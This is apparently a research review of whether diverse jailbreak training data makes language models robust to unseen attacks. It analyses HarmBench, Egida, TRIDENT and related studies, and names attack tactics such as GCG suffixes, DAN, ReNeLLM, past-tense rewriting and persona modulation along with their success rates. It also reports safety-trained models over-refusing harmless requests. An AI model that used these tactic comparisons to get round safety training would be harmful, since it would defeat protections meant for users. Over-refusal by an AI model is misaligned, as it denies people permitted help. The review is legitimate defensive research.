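*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) describes an attacker by the set of altered versions of an input that it may submit. For "[request]", the attacker assumed in training might have every role-play rewriting, while the real attacker has all of those plus every encoded version. The paper calls an attacker unforeseen if it can do everything the assumed attacker can do and more. If the training attacker can instead do everything the real one can, the model's worst-case error against the real attacker is no higher than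 its worst-case error against the training attacker. This is a clear argument for training against a broader set of attacks, but the guarantee requires that set to include the real attacker's attacks.

The gap between the two errors depends on what Dai and colleagues call variation. For a feature extractor h (the part of a network that turns an input into a vector) and a set N(x) of altered versions of an input x,

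$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x_1, x_2 \in N(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert$$

Variation is the greatest distance between the vectors of two altered versions of the same input, averaged over inputs. The extra error against the stronger attacker is at most a constant times the variation over that attacker's set of alterations. The developer can't measure that variation, so the theory assumes an expansion function, which converts variation over the known set into an upper limit on variation over the larger one. Suppose the function multiplies by 3. If a model's vectors vary by 0.2 across role-play rewritings, they vary by at most 0.6 when encoded versions are included. Reducing the variation across role-play rewritings to 0.05 lowers that limit to 0.15.

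The theory therefore favors a small spread in the trained model's features and does not cover spread in the prompts. It also shows why training has to include some attacks. If the assumed attacker can submit only the original request, variation is 0 for every model, and in general no expansion function exists.

Dai and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers by adding a penalty on variation to training. For one network, accuracy under the worst of several attacks rose from 2.48% to 12.59%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.83% to 72.91%. They proved that an expansion function exists for simple linear extractors facing attacks of limited size, but say it is unclear whether one exists for neural networks. They also warn that their bounds can be loose and may predict loss on unforeseen attacks poorly. The idea is harder to apply to text because there is no agreed way to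 measure the size of a change such as turning a request into a poem or a cipher, so there is no obvious way to say how much stronger one jailbreaker is than another.

*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) uses a much simplified model to analyze attacks on language models that append a string to the prompt. The bound on the model's error depends on the ratio of the square root of the string's length in testing to its length in training. That ratio is 1 for training at length 20 and testing at length 400, and also for training at 5 and testing at 25. Training can thus protect against attacks much longer than those it included, but the result does not extend to attacks that use a different tactic.

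### Attacks that share a mechanism

A good argument for diverse training, despite the line example, is that two prompts that look far apart may affect the model in the same way, so training on one would help against the other.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) found evidence for this in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, using four chat models and up to 25 types of jailbreak. For each type that worked, they computed a "jailbreak vector", the average difference between the model's activations on a request with the jailbreak and without it. The vectors all pointed in broadly similar directions, mostly with cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. They then subtracted one type's vector from the model's activations while it processed previously successful jailbreaks of the same and other types. On Qwen 14B, nearly every vector cut the success rate from 100% to 0%, whereas a random vector of the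 same size left it at 61%. On the other three models, the average success rate for every vector was below 14%.

Even a vector from meaningless strings of characters stopped jailbreaks written in ordinary language. This is evidence of a shared mechanism, but the researchers edited activations rather than training on the attacks. The random vector's effect also shows that some of the drop in successful jailbreaks comes from disturbing the model.

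*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that jailbreaks weaken a "refusal direction", a pattern of activation associated with refusing. Its method removes that direction during training to simulate a worst-case attack, and the paper claims this makes a large jailbreak collection unnecessary. If so, diversity of prompts would matter much less. But *HARC* (2026) finds that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and hypothesizes that only certain successful jailbreaks exploit this separation. Probes trained on activations to predict jailbreak success also give reason to doubt that all jailbreaks share one mechanism, since different attack methods seem to use different features.

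*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025) examines a related question about models instead of attack families. Angell, Brinkmann and He ran 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests against 20 open-weight models, sampling ten answers per prompt. They measured the similarity of two models by how often the models agreed on which of 10,000 harmless prompts were near neighbors. For each pair of models, they then checked how well a jailbreak's average score on one predicted its success on the other.

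Jailbreaks never transferred weakly between highly similar models. They also transferred strongly between some dissimilar ones, so similarity seems sufficient for strong transfer but not necessary. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues made one model more similar to another by training it only on the other's answers to harmless prompts and its own refusals. Jailbreaks then transferred better between the two. The researchers conclude that jailbreaks succeed partly because of a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not only because safety training fails to generalize.

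If many attacks exploit one flaw, examples from a few families might be enough to repair it. But if the flaw comes from general training, more safety examples of any kind may not fix it, and Angell and colleagues recommend separate classifiers that check the model's output. Their experiments did not vary the safety data or hold out attack families, so they do not show which possibility is right.

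### Measuring distance inside the model

In principle, distance measured inside the model is a better candidate than spread, because the theory is about how the model itself separates prompts, not how a general-purpose embedding does. Like d, though, it can't be computed without a sample of the new attack, and training changes the activations it depends on. *N-GLARE* (2025), for example, measures how far the path of a model's activations on jailbreaks lies from their path on ideal refusals, and finds that this distance closely tracks the model's tendency to refuse. But it evaluates finished models, so a developer can't use it to choose a training set.

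Jung, Han and colleagues came closer to a forecast with G-Vendi, a measure introduced in *Prismatic Synthesis* (2025). It uses a small existing model to compute the gradient of the loss on each training example, meaning the direction in which the example would push the model's weights, and applies the Vendi score to these gradients instead of to embeddings. The reasoning is that, to a first approximation, training on one example reduces the loss on another in proportion to the dot product of their gradients, so two examples whose gradients are at right angles don't help each other. If the test cases are unknown and could lie in any direction, gradients that cover many directions are the best preparation.

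Jung and colleagues trained more than 300 models on subsets of synthetic data, controlling for size and quality, and scored them on unfamiliar benchmarks. The table gives the Spearman correlations with those scores. Skill entropy is closely related to tactic entropy and uses a language model to label the reasoning skills in each problem.

| Measure of the training set | Mathematics | Language inference |
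|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Skill entropy | 0.81 | not applicable |
| Mean pairwise embedding distance | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Entropy of word pairs | 0.74 | 0.66 |

Embedding distance was a fairly good predictor here, but it failed when a set had varied topics and little variety in reasoning. Jung and colleagues built one set with many reasoning patterns and few personas, and another with many personas and few patterns. At 10,000 examples, the second set had the higher Vendi score on embeddings (24.5 against 22.0), but its models reached only 38% of a reference model's performance, compared with 55% for the first. G-Vendi ranked the two sets correctly.

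None of these training sets contained jailbreaks, and gradients could be less informative for safety data. The gradient depends on the response as well as the prompt, and refusals tend to resemble one another, so G-Vendi might reflect differences in the wording of refusals more than differences in attack tactic. The assumption that test cases could lie in any direction is also less plausible for jailbreaks, because attackers deliberately search for directions that training missed.

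## Experiments that change the diversity of the training set

The evidence for G-Vendi comes from mathematics and language inference, but two groups have trained models on safety data of varying diversity and then attacked them. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues concluded that variety of attack styles and topics matters less than the amount of data. Wu and colleagues concluded that variety of wording, harmful intent and jailbreak tactics all make a model safer. Their measurements conflict less than their conclusions. Much of the benefit that Wu and colleagues credit to mixing tactics comes from two tests that share a tactic with the mixed training set, and the mixed set also contains stronger attacks than the comparison sets.

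### The claim in HarmBench

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues present their result as contrary to earlier work on the HarmBench benchmark. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses. They also trained a model to resist GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters to append to a request. Their training method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each of 500 steps, GCG improves eight of them against the current version of the model. Training then makes the harmful answer less probable and a fixed refusal more probable, and a third term in the loss trains the model on ordinary conversations to keep it useful. Every 50 steps, R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool to make the prompts more diverse, but this varies only the strings, because every prompt uses the same tactic.

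Mazeika and colleagues compared the resulting model with Zephyr 7B, which was trained from the same base model. The figures below are attack success rates (ASRs), in percent, on HarmBench's test requests.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, the attack used in training | 69.4 | 6.3 |
| Plain requests | 67.8 | 15.0 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.5 | 13.7 |
| AutoDAN | 75.6 | 17.2 |
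| Stochastic few-shot prompting | 63.7 | 43.1 |
| PAIR | 59.1 | 47.8 |
| TAP | 67.8 | 61.9 |

TAP resembles PAIR but explores several revisions of a prompt at once. In stochastic few-shot prompting, a language model writes new attacks from examples of earlier ones. Mazeika and colleagues found that R2D2 helped less against these three methods, which they describe as dissimilar to GCG. They inferred that training on several diverse attacks "may be necessary" for robustness that generalizes.

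This is a hedged inference from a model trained on one kind of attack. The experiment shows that one kind was not enough. Mazeika and colleagues did not train a second model on two or more kinds for comparison, so we can't tell whether several would have been enough, or how many it would take.

Similarity to GCG also explains the table only loosely. Human-written jailbreaks look nothing like GCG's strings of characters, yet their success rate fell by 53 points. What each attack does to the request may explain most of the figures. GCG adds text to an unchanged request, and human-written templates and AutoDAN mostly wrap text around one, whereas PAIR and TAP rewrite the request. A model that had learned to refuse whenever it recognized the plain request would produce roughly this pattern. If that is right, training on one more attack that rewrites requests would help more than training on five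 more that append strings, and the number of attacks in the training set would predict robustness poorly.

### Egida: more styles, more topics, more data

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues varied the number of attack styles. The table lists the topics and styles on each side of the split in their dataset, Egida.

| | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Violent crimes; cybercrime; sexual crimes and erotic content; hate and harassment; fake news; dangerous acts and self-harm | Illegal weapons and substances; non-violent crimes; health |
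| Attack styles | DeepInception; two kinds of distraction; three kinds of special instruction; ReNeLLM with a LaTeX or Python frame; past tense; structured formatting; technical report | DAN; seven FuzzLLM templates; ReNeLLM with a teacher's frame |

ReNeLLM is the method mentioned earlier whose frames fall on both sides of the split. The test styles are also hard, since DAN and the teacher's frame drew the most unsafe answers from the original models.

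The four models were the chat versions of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion), which their developers had already aligned, partly by preference optimization. Each model's training set contains only prompts that the model had answered unsafely, so the sets range from 2,153 to 6,410 prompts.

In the volume experiment, each model trained on increasingly large samples of its training set. Attack success rate (ASR) fell by 10 to 30 points. Most of the drop came within the first 2,000 examples, except for Qwen 2.5 7B, which kept improving roughly in proportion to the amount of data.

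To test variety, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues built subsets with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 12 attack styles, and others with 1, 2, 4 or 6 topics, and trained on increasing amounts of each. (The training side of the split lists 11 styles, so the twelfth is presumably the plain request.) They report the ASRs only in plots. In their summary, more variety lowers ASR "locally in some cases, but not significantly", and the amount of data has a stronger effect. They are slightly more positive in their conclusion, where they write that variety of styles and topics helps with robustness but "is not fundamental".

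In one respect, this experiment is the best test so far of a measure that a developer could compute before training. It compares five levels of tactic coverage, which is the number of styles in a training set, and tests on attacks that none of the sets contained. If coverage predicted robustness well, ASR at a given amount of data should have fallen fairly steadily from one style to twelve, and apparently it didn't.

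The experiment also has weaknesses, and several of them would hide a real effect:

- The paper describes no statistical test, so "significantly" probably has its everyday meaning. It counts 270 training runs in total, or about 68 per model. Those runs had to cover the different sizes, styles and topics, plus a separate study of mixing in harmless data, which leaves little room for repeating a run to see how much the result moves.
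- A one-style set depends heavily on which style it contains. ASR varied much more between attack styles than between topics, and the hardest styles differed from model to model.
- Size and variety were not fully independent. Egida has 2,949 questions in all, and fewer in the training topics, so a single style can supply only that many prompts at most. The largest training sets had to contain several styles.
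- More styles can mean fewer requests. A set of 1,200 prompts in one style needs 1,200 different requests, but in twelve styles it could use as few as 100. Every rewritten version of a request also has the same chosen answer. Depending on the sampling, a gain from extra styles could cancel against a loss of variety in requests and answers.

The topic result has a similar limit. Six broad topics are not many, and a model that already refuses plain requests about violence has probably learned most of what it needs to refuse plain requests about weapons.

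### TRIDENT: variety of wording and intent

Wu and colleagues ran three ablations, each removing one component to see what it contributes. They started from a Llama 3.1 8B model that they call unaligned. It appears to be the pretrained version, because they report that it often repeated the question instead of answering. After they fine-tuned it, GPT-4o mini scored each test answer for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

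The wording ablation compared TRIDENT-CORE, the dataset without jailbreak tactics, with two less varied versions of it. One version used the prompts with the highest self-BLEU. For the other, a language model rewrote the prompts in simpler vocabulary while keeping their intent. All three training sets had 3,000 examples. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Test | No safety training | Repetitive wording | Simplified wording | Full variety |
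|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| XSTest | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| AdvBench | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Prompts from other training datasets | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Prompts from TRIDENT-CORE | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| SC-Safety (Chinese) | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

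The fully varied set did best on all seven tests, but the two narrow sets may differ from it in more than wording. Selecting for repetition probably narrowed the topics as well, because prompts that share many words often ask for similar things. The simplified set is a cleaner comparison, unless the rewriting also made the prompts blander or less natural.

These tests also provide little evidence about jailbreaks. TRIDENT-CORE contains none, and most of the test prompts seem to be direct requests. The untrained model's ASRs on XSTest and AdvBench were 0.29 and 0.31 here, compared with 0.41 and 0.44 in the tactic ablation below, where Wu and colleagues added a jailbreak to the prompts. So the prompts here were probably the plain versions. Of the seven test sets, Wu and colleagues class only StrongREJECT as jailbreak-enhanced, and on it the varied set beat the better of the two narrow sets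 by just 3 points.

In the intent ablation, Wu and colleagues trained one model on prompts from two categories of harm, violent and non-violent crimes, and another on prompts drawn at random from all 14 categories. They used only prompts of 20 to 50 tokens to hold wording constant, but this controls length more than vocabulary. They attacked both models with TRIDENT-CORE prompts from each category and published the ASRs as a chart. Both models were safer than the untrained one. The model trained on two categories did somewhat better than the other model in those categories and worse in the remaining twelve.

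That is what one would expect when the training data matches the test. If the two sets were the same size and roughly balanced, the narrow one had about seven times as many examples of each of its categories. The broad model was not tested on any category missing from its training, so the ablation can't show whether variety of intent helps with new kinds of harm. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested this by attacking models trained on one to six topics with requests on three others, and found no clear benefit.

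The ablation's narrow training set covered only the two crime categories out of 14, but it may have been quite diverse by embedding spread. When Wu and colleagues plotted embeddings of the whole dataset, those two categories spread over most of the map, while the other twelve formed distinct clusters.

### TRIDENT: variety of tactics

The tactic ablation comes closest to the question of unseen jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues built three sets from the same sample of TRIDENT-CORE requests, so only the tactics should differ. For the first set they rewrote every request in the past tense, and for the second they applied ReNeLLM to every request. The third set contains the entries built on those requests in TRIDENT-EDGE, their dataset with mixed tactics. Each of these entries uses one of six methods: encoding in a cipher, hiding the request in code, translation into a less common language, past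 tense, persona modulation (adapting the request to the style of a persona) or ReNeLLM.

| Test | No safety training | Past tense only | ReNeLLM only | Six methods mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| XSTest, in the past tense | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| AdvBench, with persona modulation | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| SC-Safety (Chinese) | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
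| StrongREJECT | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| DAN | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| JailbreakV | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Wu and colleagues think the last column confirms that diverse tactics are crucial for a robust defense. They add that tactics are similar enough that training on some also makes tactics outside the training set less successful.

### Tests that reuse a training tactic

Two rows of the table test the model trained on the mixed set against tactics it saw in training. The XSTest prompts use the past tense and the AdvBench prompts use persona modulation, and both methods are among the six in the mixed set. Both methods were new to the ReNeLLM-only model.

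The mixed set's lead over the ReNeLLM-only set is largest on these two overlapping tests, at 17 points on XSTest and 27 on AdvBench. On the other five tests, the lead is 5, 0, 9, 6 and 5 points, an average of 5. The two overlapping tests account for 44 of the 69 points of improvement across the table.

The AdvBench row shows how little protection can carry over between tactics. The model trained only on past-tense prompts had an ASR of 0.49 against persona modulation, slightly worse than with no safety training. The model trained only on ReNeLLM prompts had an ASR of 0.36. The mixed set included persona modulation, so a developer who looked only at the fall from 0.36 to 0.09 would wrongly conclude that variety had prepared the model for a new tactic.

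DAN and JailbreakV are better but imperfect tests. Many DAN templates give the model a new character to play, which is close to persona modulation. The ReNeLLM-only set lowered ASR by 23 points on DAN and 21 on JailbreakV, and the mixed set lowered it by a further 6 and 5, so a single method accounted for about four fifths of the total improvement. However, ReNeLLM combines paraphrasing, changes of structure and misspelling, so the ReNeLLM-only set is less narrow than its name suggests. The mixed set lowered ASR by 10 and 9 points more than the past-tense set, which uses only one tactic.

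Overlap can't be the whole explanation, though. On the past-tense version of XSTest, the model trained only on past-tense prompts had an ASR of 0.12, while the mixed-set model had an ASR of 0.03. Yet only about a sixth of the mixed set would be in the past tense if the six methods were equally common. Something else in the mixed set must have helped, perhaps its variety or the strength of its attacks.

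### Stronger attacks in the mixed set

The mixed set contains only rewritten prompts that got past Llama 3.1 8B. Wu and colleagues describe no such filter for the single-method sets.

TRIDENT's measurements of attack strength show the filter's effect. The paper tests seven models against TRIDENT-EDGE, which mixes jailbreak methods, and against six versions of TRIDENT-CORE, each rewritten entirely with one method. On Llama 3.0 8B, the single-method versions succeeded between 27% and 42% of the time, and TRIDENT-EDGE succeeded 81% of the time. On GPT-4o mini, the best single method succeeded 13% of the time and TRIDENT-EDGE 32%. TRIDENT-EDGE had the highest success rate on all seven models.

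Wu and colleagues conclude that combining diverse tactics makes the attacks more effective. But each prompt in the mixed set uses only one of the six methods, so the set's success rate is a weighted average of the methods' rates. If those rates are between 27% and 42%, no mixture can reach 81%. Keeping only the prompts that worked can easily produce a rate that high. For example, if every method works on a third of requests, rewriting 300 requests and keeping everything gives a set that succeeds about a third of the time, while keeping only the 100 or so that worked gives one that succeeds almost every time on the model used for filtering and, because strong attacks often transfer, quite often on others.

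The mixed training set therefore differs from the ReNeLLM-only set in at least two ways, and the ablation can't separate their effects. Stronger attacks plausibly teach a model more, since an example it already handles well changes its weights very little. Filtering the past-tense and ReNeLLM sets by the same rule and cutting all the sets to the same size would have shown how much of the gain remains when only the tactics differ.

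Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues held attack strength roughly constant, probably unintentionally, because every prompt in their narrow and varied training sets had already jailbroken the model they trained. Variety had almost no effect in their experiment, which fits the idea that part of TRIDENT's gain comes from attack strength.

### One run and one judge

Wu and colleagues report one score for each training set on each test. The mixed set's ASRs match those in their separate comparison of whole datasets on all five tests that the two tables share, so both sets of results probably come from one trained model. If so, the mixed set's doing best on all seven tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single lucky training run could do well on all of them.

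The smaller gaps are also close to sampling error. If a test contains 500 prompts, the gap between ASRs of 0.26 and 0.20 has a margin of error of about ±5 points, not counting variation between training runs. The 27-point gap on AdvBench is well outside that range, but the 6-point gap on DAN is barely outside it.

The judge, GPT-4o mini, may also have exaggerated the gains on the tests with overlapping tactics. For their comparison of datasets, Wu and colleagues asked three language-processing professionals to rate answers without knowing which model wrote them. The table compares the attack success rates based on their ratings with those based on GPT-4o mini's.

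| Test | Model | GPT-4o mini | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, in the past tense | No safety training | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| | Trained on the mixed set | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| AdvBench, with persona modulation | No safety training | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| | Trained on the mixed set | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Prompts from TRIDENT-EDGE | No safety training | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| | Trained on the mixed set | 0.18 | 0.12 |

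Wu and colleagues describe the human and automated ratings as strongly consistent, which is fair for the ordering but not for the size of the effect. On XSTest, ASR fell by 38 points after training as rated by GPT-4o mini and by 23 as rated by people. On prompts from TRIDENT-EDGE, GPT-4o mini counted twice as many successes against the untrained model as people did. There are no published human ratings for the models trained on past tense or ReNeLLM alone, so it is unknown whether the gaps between training sets would also shrink under human rating.

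The two groups also measure attack success differently. Llama Guard 3, the judge in the Egida experiments, labels an answer safe or unsafe. In TRIDENT, a partly harmful answer that scores 4 out of 5 counts as a failed attack. If varied training turned many scores of 5 into scores of 4, TRIDENT's ASR would fall sharply, but the ASR measured with Llama Guard might hardly change.

### Why the experiments disagree

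The models' starting points may matter as much as the tests and the filter. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues added a few thousand examples to chat models whose developers had already trained them to refuse. Outsiders can't inspect that earlier training data, but it may well have included several attack families, in which case even the one-style models had seen a variety of attacks. Wu and colleagues started from a model with little or no safety training, so it had to learn to refuse almost entirely from their training set. Variety could matter a great deal when a model is first learning to refuse and much less later.

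Some evidence suggests that earlier training has the largest effect on robustness. In the Egida experiments, Llama 3.1 8B became safer than Qwen 2.5 72B after only 1,000 examples, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found nothing in the published descriptions of the two model families that explained the difference. Mazeika and colleagues also found that ASR was stable within model families and varied widely between them. If the developer's earlier choices have an effect this large, a modest effect of variety in a small additional dataset would be hard to detect with four models.

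The training methods differ too. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used preference optimization, while Wu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning. Neither group tried both methods, so it is unknown whether the training method changes how much variety helps.

On attacks outside the training set, the results of TRIDENT and Egida are closer than their conclusions suggest. In TRIDENT, going from one method to six lowers ASR on DAN and JailbreakV by 5 to 10 points, though some unknown part of that comes from stronger attacks in the mixed set. In Egida, going from one style to twelve lowers ASR a little in some cases. Variety of tactics probably helps somewhat against unseen jailbreaks, but neither experiment can distinguish the effect from noise with much confidence. The large gains come from training on the tactic that the attacker later uses.

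Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues counted styles and topics, and Wu and colleagues compared training sets they had built to be more or less varied. Neither group computed a wording or embedding measure for each of its sets and compared the values with ASR. The count of styles was therefore tested directly on held-out attacks, and it predicted robustness poorly. Self-BLEU was tested indirectly, and the set chosen for its high self-BLEU gave a less robust model, mostly against plain requests.

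### Volume against variety

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' claim that volume matters more than variety depends on the ranges they tested. Their volume curves start from the original model, so they include the large gain from having any of this training. Their variety comparison starts from one style, after much of that gain has happened. Three of the four models had made most of their improvement by about 2,000 examples, and beyond that point the advantage of more data is also smaller.

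In a separate experiment, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues replaced safety data with general preference data in proportions from 25% to 100%. Every proportion produced a less safe model than the safety data alone, so they advise against mixing the two.

Training on more data can also make a model refuse harmless requests. ASR doesn't measure this, since a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues measured it with OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful. Llama 3.1 70B, the safest of the four models after training, refused more than 20% of them once it had trained on close to 4,000 examples. Refusal rates for the other three stayed fairly stable up to about 6,500 examples, so the drop in their ASR with more data probably didn't come from indiscriminate refusal.

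Larger training sets made Llama 3.1 8B refuse many harmless requests. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues added requests from other datasets, applied the same training styles to them, and trained on up to 100,000 examples. With 50,000, the model refused up to 35% of the harmless requests in the main collection and 70% of those in a harder subset. Qwen 2.5 72B kept a stable refusal rate at every size. Adding examples without adding styles may teach some models to refuse the styles themselves, much as Claude v1.3 refused a harmless question inside a role-play prompt. The experiment didn't include a set of the same size with more styles, which would have shown whether variety reduces the problem.

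*GuardNet* (2026), which describes a detector of malicious prompts, takes the opposite view to Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues and assumes that diversity of attacks matters more than the volume of data. Its builders cap each source at 8,000 samples and set minimum quotas for categories such as role-play jailbreaks and multilingual attacks. They also weight each sample by 1/√n, where n is the size of its source, so a source's total weight grows with √n. A source with 8,000 prompts therefore supplies 4 times as many training examples as a source with 500, instead of the 16 times it would supply under proportional sampling. The training set also includes harmless role play and short commands that resemble attacks, to keep the detector from flagging every prompt with an unusual form. These precautions are sensible, but they assume that diversity helps and don't measure whether it does.

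*Steering Beyond the Support* offers a more direct comparison, though the variety is in the model's activations. Its defense trains against simulated jailbreak activations, and the researchers measured how much of the space occupied by real jailbreak activations the simulated ones covered. On Llama 3 8B, coverage of every attack family rose quickly during training, and robustness rose with it. Without the adversarial part of the training, coverage stayed low and robustness plateaued at a lower level, so the amount of simulated data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the adversarial step also makes the simulated attacks harder to resist, so this comparison, like the one in TRIDENT, changes both strength and coverage.

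## Correlations across existing safety datasets

Another way to test whether diversity scores predict robustness is to compare published safety datasets. No study published by October 2026 appears to have correlated diversity scores with ASR on held-out attacks across many jailbreak training sets. The tables in *TRIDENT* allow a small version of this analysis with six datasets, and a few other studies cover related questions.

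*Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures* (2026) compares seven systems that use language models to write SQL injections, inputs that make a website's database run the attacker's commands. The study correlated six measures of the diversity of each system's output with the share of inputs that got past the defenses. None of the correlations was significant. The Pearson coefficient was −0.09 for uniqueness and −0.23 for overall diversity, and the paper concludes that diversity has a minimal effect on success. But with seven systems, a Pearson coefficient has to reach about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relation. It also trained no model on the attacks, so it did not directly test whether diverse training data improves defense.

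### Six datasets and one model

Wu and colleagues compared their own data with six earlier datasets:

- AART, which a language model generated by combining elements within categories of risk
- ATTAQ, which combines prompts filtered from older datasets with others that uncensored models wrote, partly from descriptions of crimes on Wikipedia
- HH_RLHF, in which crowdworkers tried to draw harmful answers from a model over several turns
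- SAFE_RLHF, whose prompts a program generated from risk categories and sample examples
- WildBreak, their name for the WildTeaming group's dataset
- WildChat, from which they kept only harmful requests that real users had sent to ChatGPT

They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 prompts from each dataset and attacked the resulting models with seven benchmarks. Five are HarmBench, StrongREJECT, the Chinese set SC-Safety, XSTest in the past tense and AdvBench with persona modulation. They built the other two, Basebench from AART, ATTAQ, HH_RLHF and SAFE_RLHF prompts, and Edgebench from TRIDENT-EDGE prompts.

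The next table orders the datasets by robustness. The ASRs are averages over the seven benchmarks, judged first by GPT-4o mini and then by people. Intent entropy is the entropy of the prompts' distribution over 100 categories of harmful intent. The last column gives the average number of tactics per prompt, out of ten common ones, calculated by adding up the share of prompts that use each.

| Dataset | ASR, GPT-4o mini | ASR, human raters | Self-BLEU | Intent entropy | Inertia | Tactics per prompt |
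|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBreak | 0.104 | 0.100 | 0.05 | 5.49 | 49.72 | 2.78 |
| AART | 0.124 | 0.143 | 0.13 | 5.19 | 41.17 | 1.45 |
| ATTAQ | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.08 | 5.08 | 33.70 | 1.81 |
| WildChat | 0.166 | 0.137 | 0.04 | 5.56 | 35.81 | 1.25 |
| SAFE_RLHF | 0.186 | 0.136 | 0.06 | 5.25 | 36.00 | 1.62 |
| HH_RLHF | 0.317 | 0.187 | 0.04 | 5.51 | 32.75 | 0.92 |

Without safety training, the model's average ASR was 0.381 according to GPT-4o mini and 0.276 according to the human raters.

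### The rank correlations

Wu and colleagues publish no correlations between these columns. The ones below are new arithmetic on their tables. Take inertia as an example. Four of the six datasets have the same rank for inertia as for robustness (by GPT-4o mini). ATTAQ and SAFE_RLHF are each two places off, so the squared differences add up to 8 and Spearman's coefficient is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{6 \times 35} = 0.77.$$

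In the next table, a positive coefficient means that more diverse datasets tended to produce more robust models. The sign for self-BLEU is reversed to match. Tactic entropy covers the same ten tactics. The middle column covers only AART, ATTAQ, WildBreak and WildChat, for reasons explained below.

| Measure | Six datasets, GPT-4o mini | Four datasets, GPT-4o mini | Six datasets, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
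| Type-token ratio | −0.03 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Self-BLEU | −0.49 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Intent entropy | −0.37 | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Inertia | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Tactics per prompt | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Tactic entropy | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

With six datasets, a correlation coefficient needs to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the GPT-4o mini results does. If all six measures were unrelated to robustness and to one another, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one would have a coefficient of 0.77 or higher.

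The coefficients' signs are suggestive, though. The measures of tactics and the embedding measure have positive coefficients in all three columns, while self-BLEU and intent entropy have negative ones. AART has by far the most repetitive wording of the six datasets, yet it produced the second most robust model, and HH_RLHF, which ties for the least repetitive, produced the least robust. In the wording ablation, by contrast, the repetitive selection produced the less robust model. That ablation was much better suited to isolating the effect of wording because it drew all its prompts from one source, while the published datasets also differ in other ways.

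The 0.94 for tactics per prompt under human rating is the only coefficient in the table that passes the threshold. It is fragile because the human-rated ASRs of SAFE_RLHF, WildChat and AART are so close (0.136 to 0.143) that reordering them could move it anywhere from 0.77 to 1. The chance that at least one of six unrelated measures would reach 0.94 in either direction is about one in ten.

Ratings of example quality correlate with robustness nearly as well as diversity does. Three language-processing professionals scored 50 examples from each dataset from 1 to 5, based on how malicious the prompt was and how well the response dealt with it. The average scores range from 2.66 for AART to 3.60 for WildBreak. Their rank correlation with robustness is 0.89 when humans judge robustness, but only 0.43 when GPT-4o mini does. WildBreak could therefore have produced the most robust model because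 it had more tactics or because it had better examples.

### What else separates the six datasets

The most obvious confound is that the responses came from different sources. AART, ATTAQ, WildBreak and WildChat contain only prompts, so Wu and colleagues generated responses for them with their own method. HH_RLHF and SAFE_RLHF apparently kept their original responses, and the models trained on them were the least robust, as judged by GPT-4o mini. The difference in responses alone could explain that result.

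The model trained on HH_RLHF seems to have learned little about refusing. It answered 46% of the HarmBench prompts without refusal wording, compared with 41% for the untrained model and 12% for the AART-trained model. On AdvBench its ASR was 0.46, slightly worse than the untrained model's 0.44. The diversity of the HH_RLHF prompts can hardly matter much if the responses don't demonstrate refusal.

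Among the four datasets with generated responses, the coefficients for inertia and tactics per prompt rise to 0.80. But four of the 24 possible orderings of four datasets give 0.80 or more, and even a perfect correlation would not be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. The coefficient for tactic entropy falls from 0.83 to 0.40, which suggests that much of the original correlation came from ranking at the bottom the two datasets that have their own responses.

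The positive results also depend heavily on the two datasets at the extremes. WildBreak ranks first on inertia, tactics per prompt, tactic entropy and robustness, and HH_RLHF ranks last on all four. Among the other four datasets, the correlation with robustness is 0.20 for inertia and 0 for tactics per prompt, so neither measure can rank those datasets by robustness.

WildBreak's lead on tactics may come partly from the labelling method. Wu and colleagues labelled tactics with the method of the WildTeaming group, which also built WildBreak from its own list of tactics. Labelling based on such a list will tend to identify more tactics in WildBreak than in other datasets.

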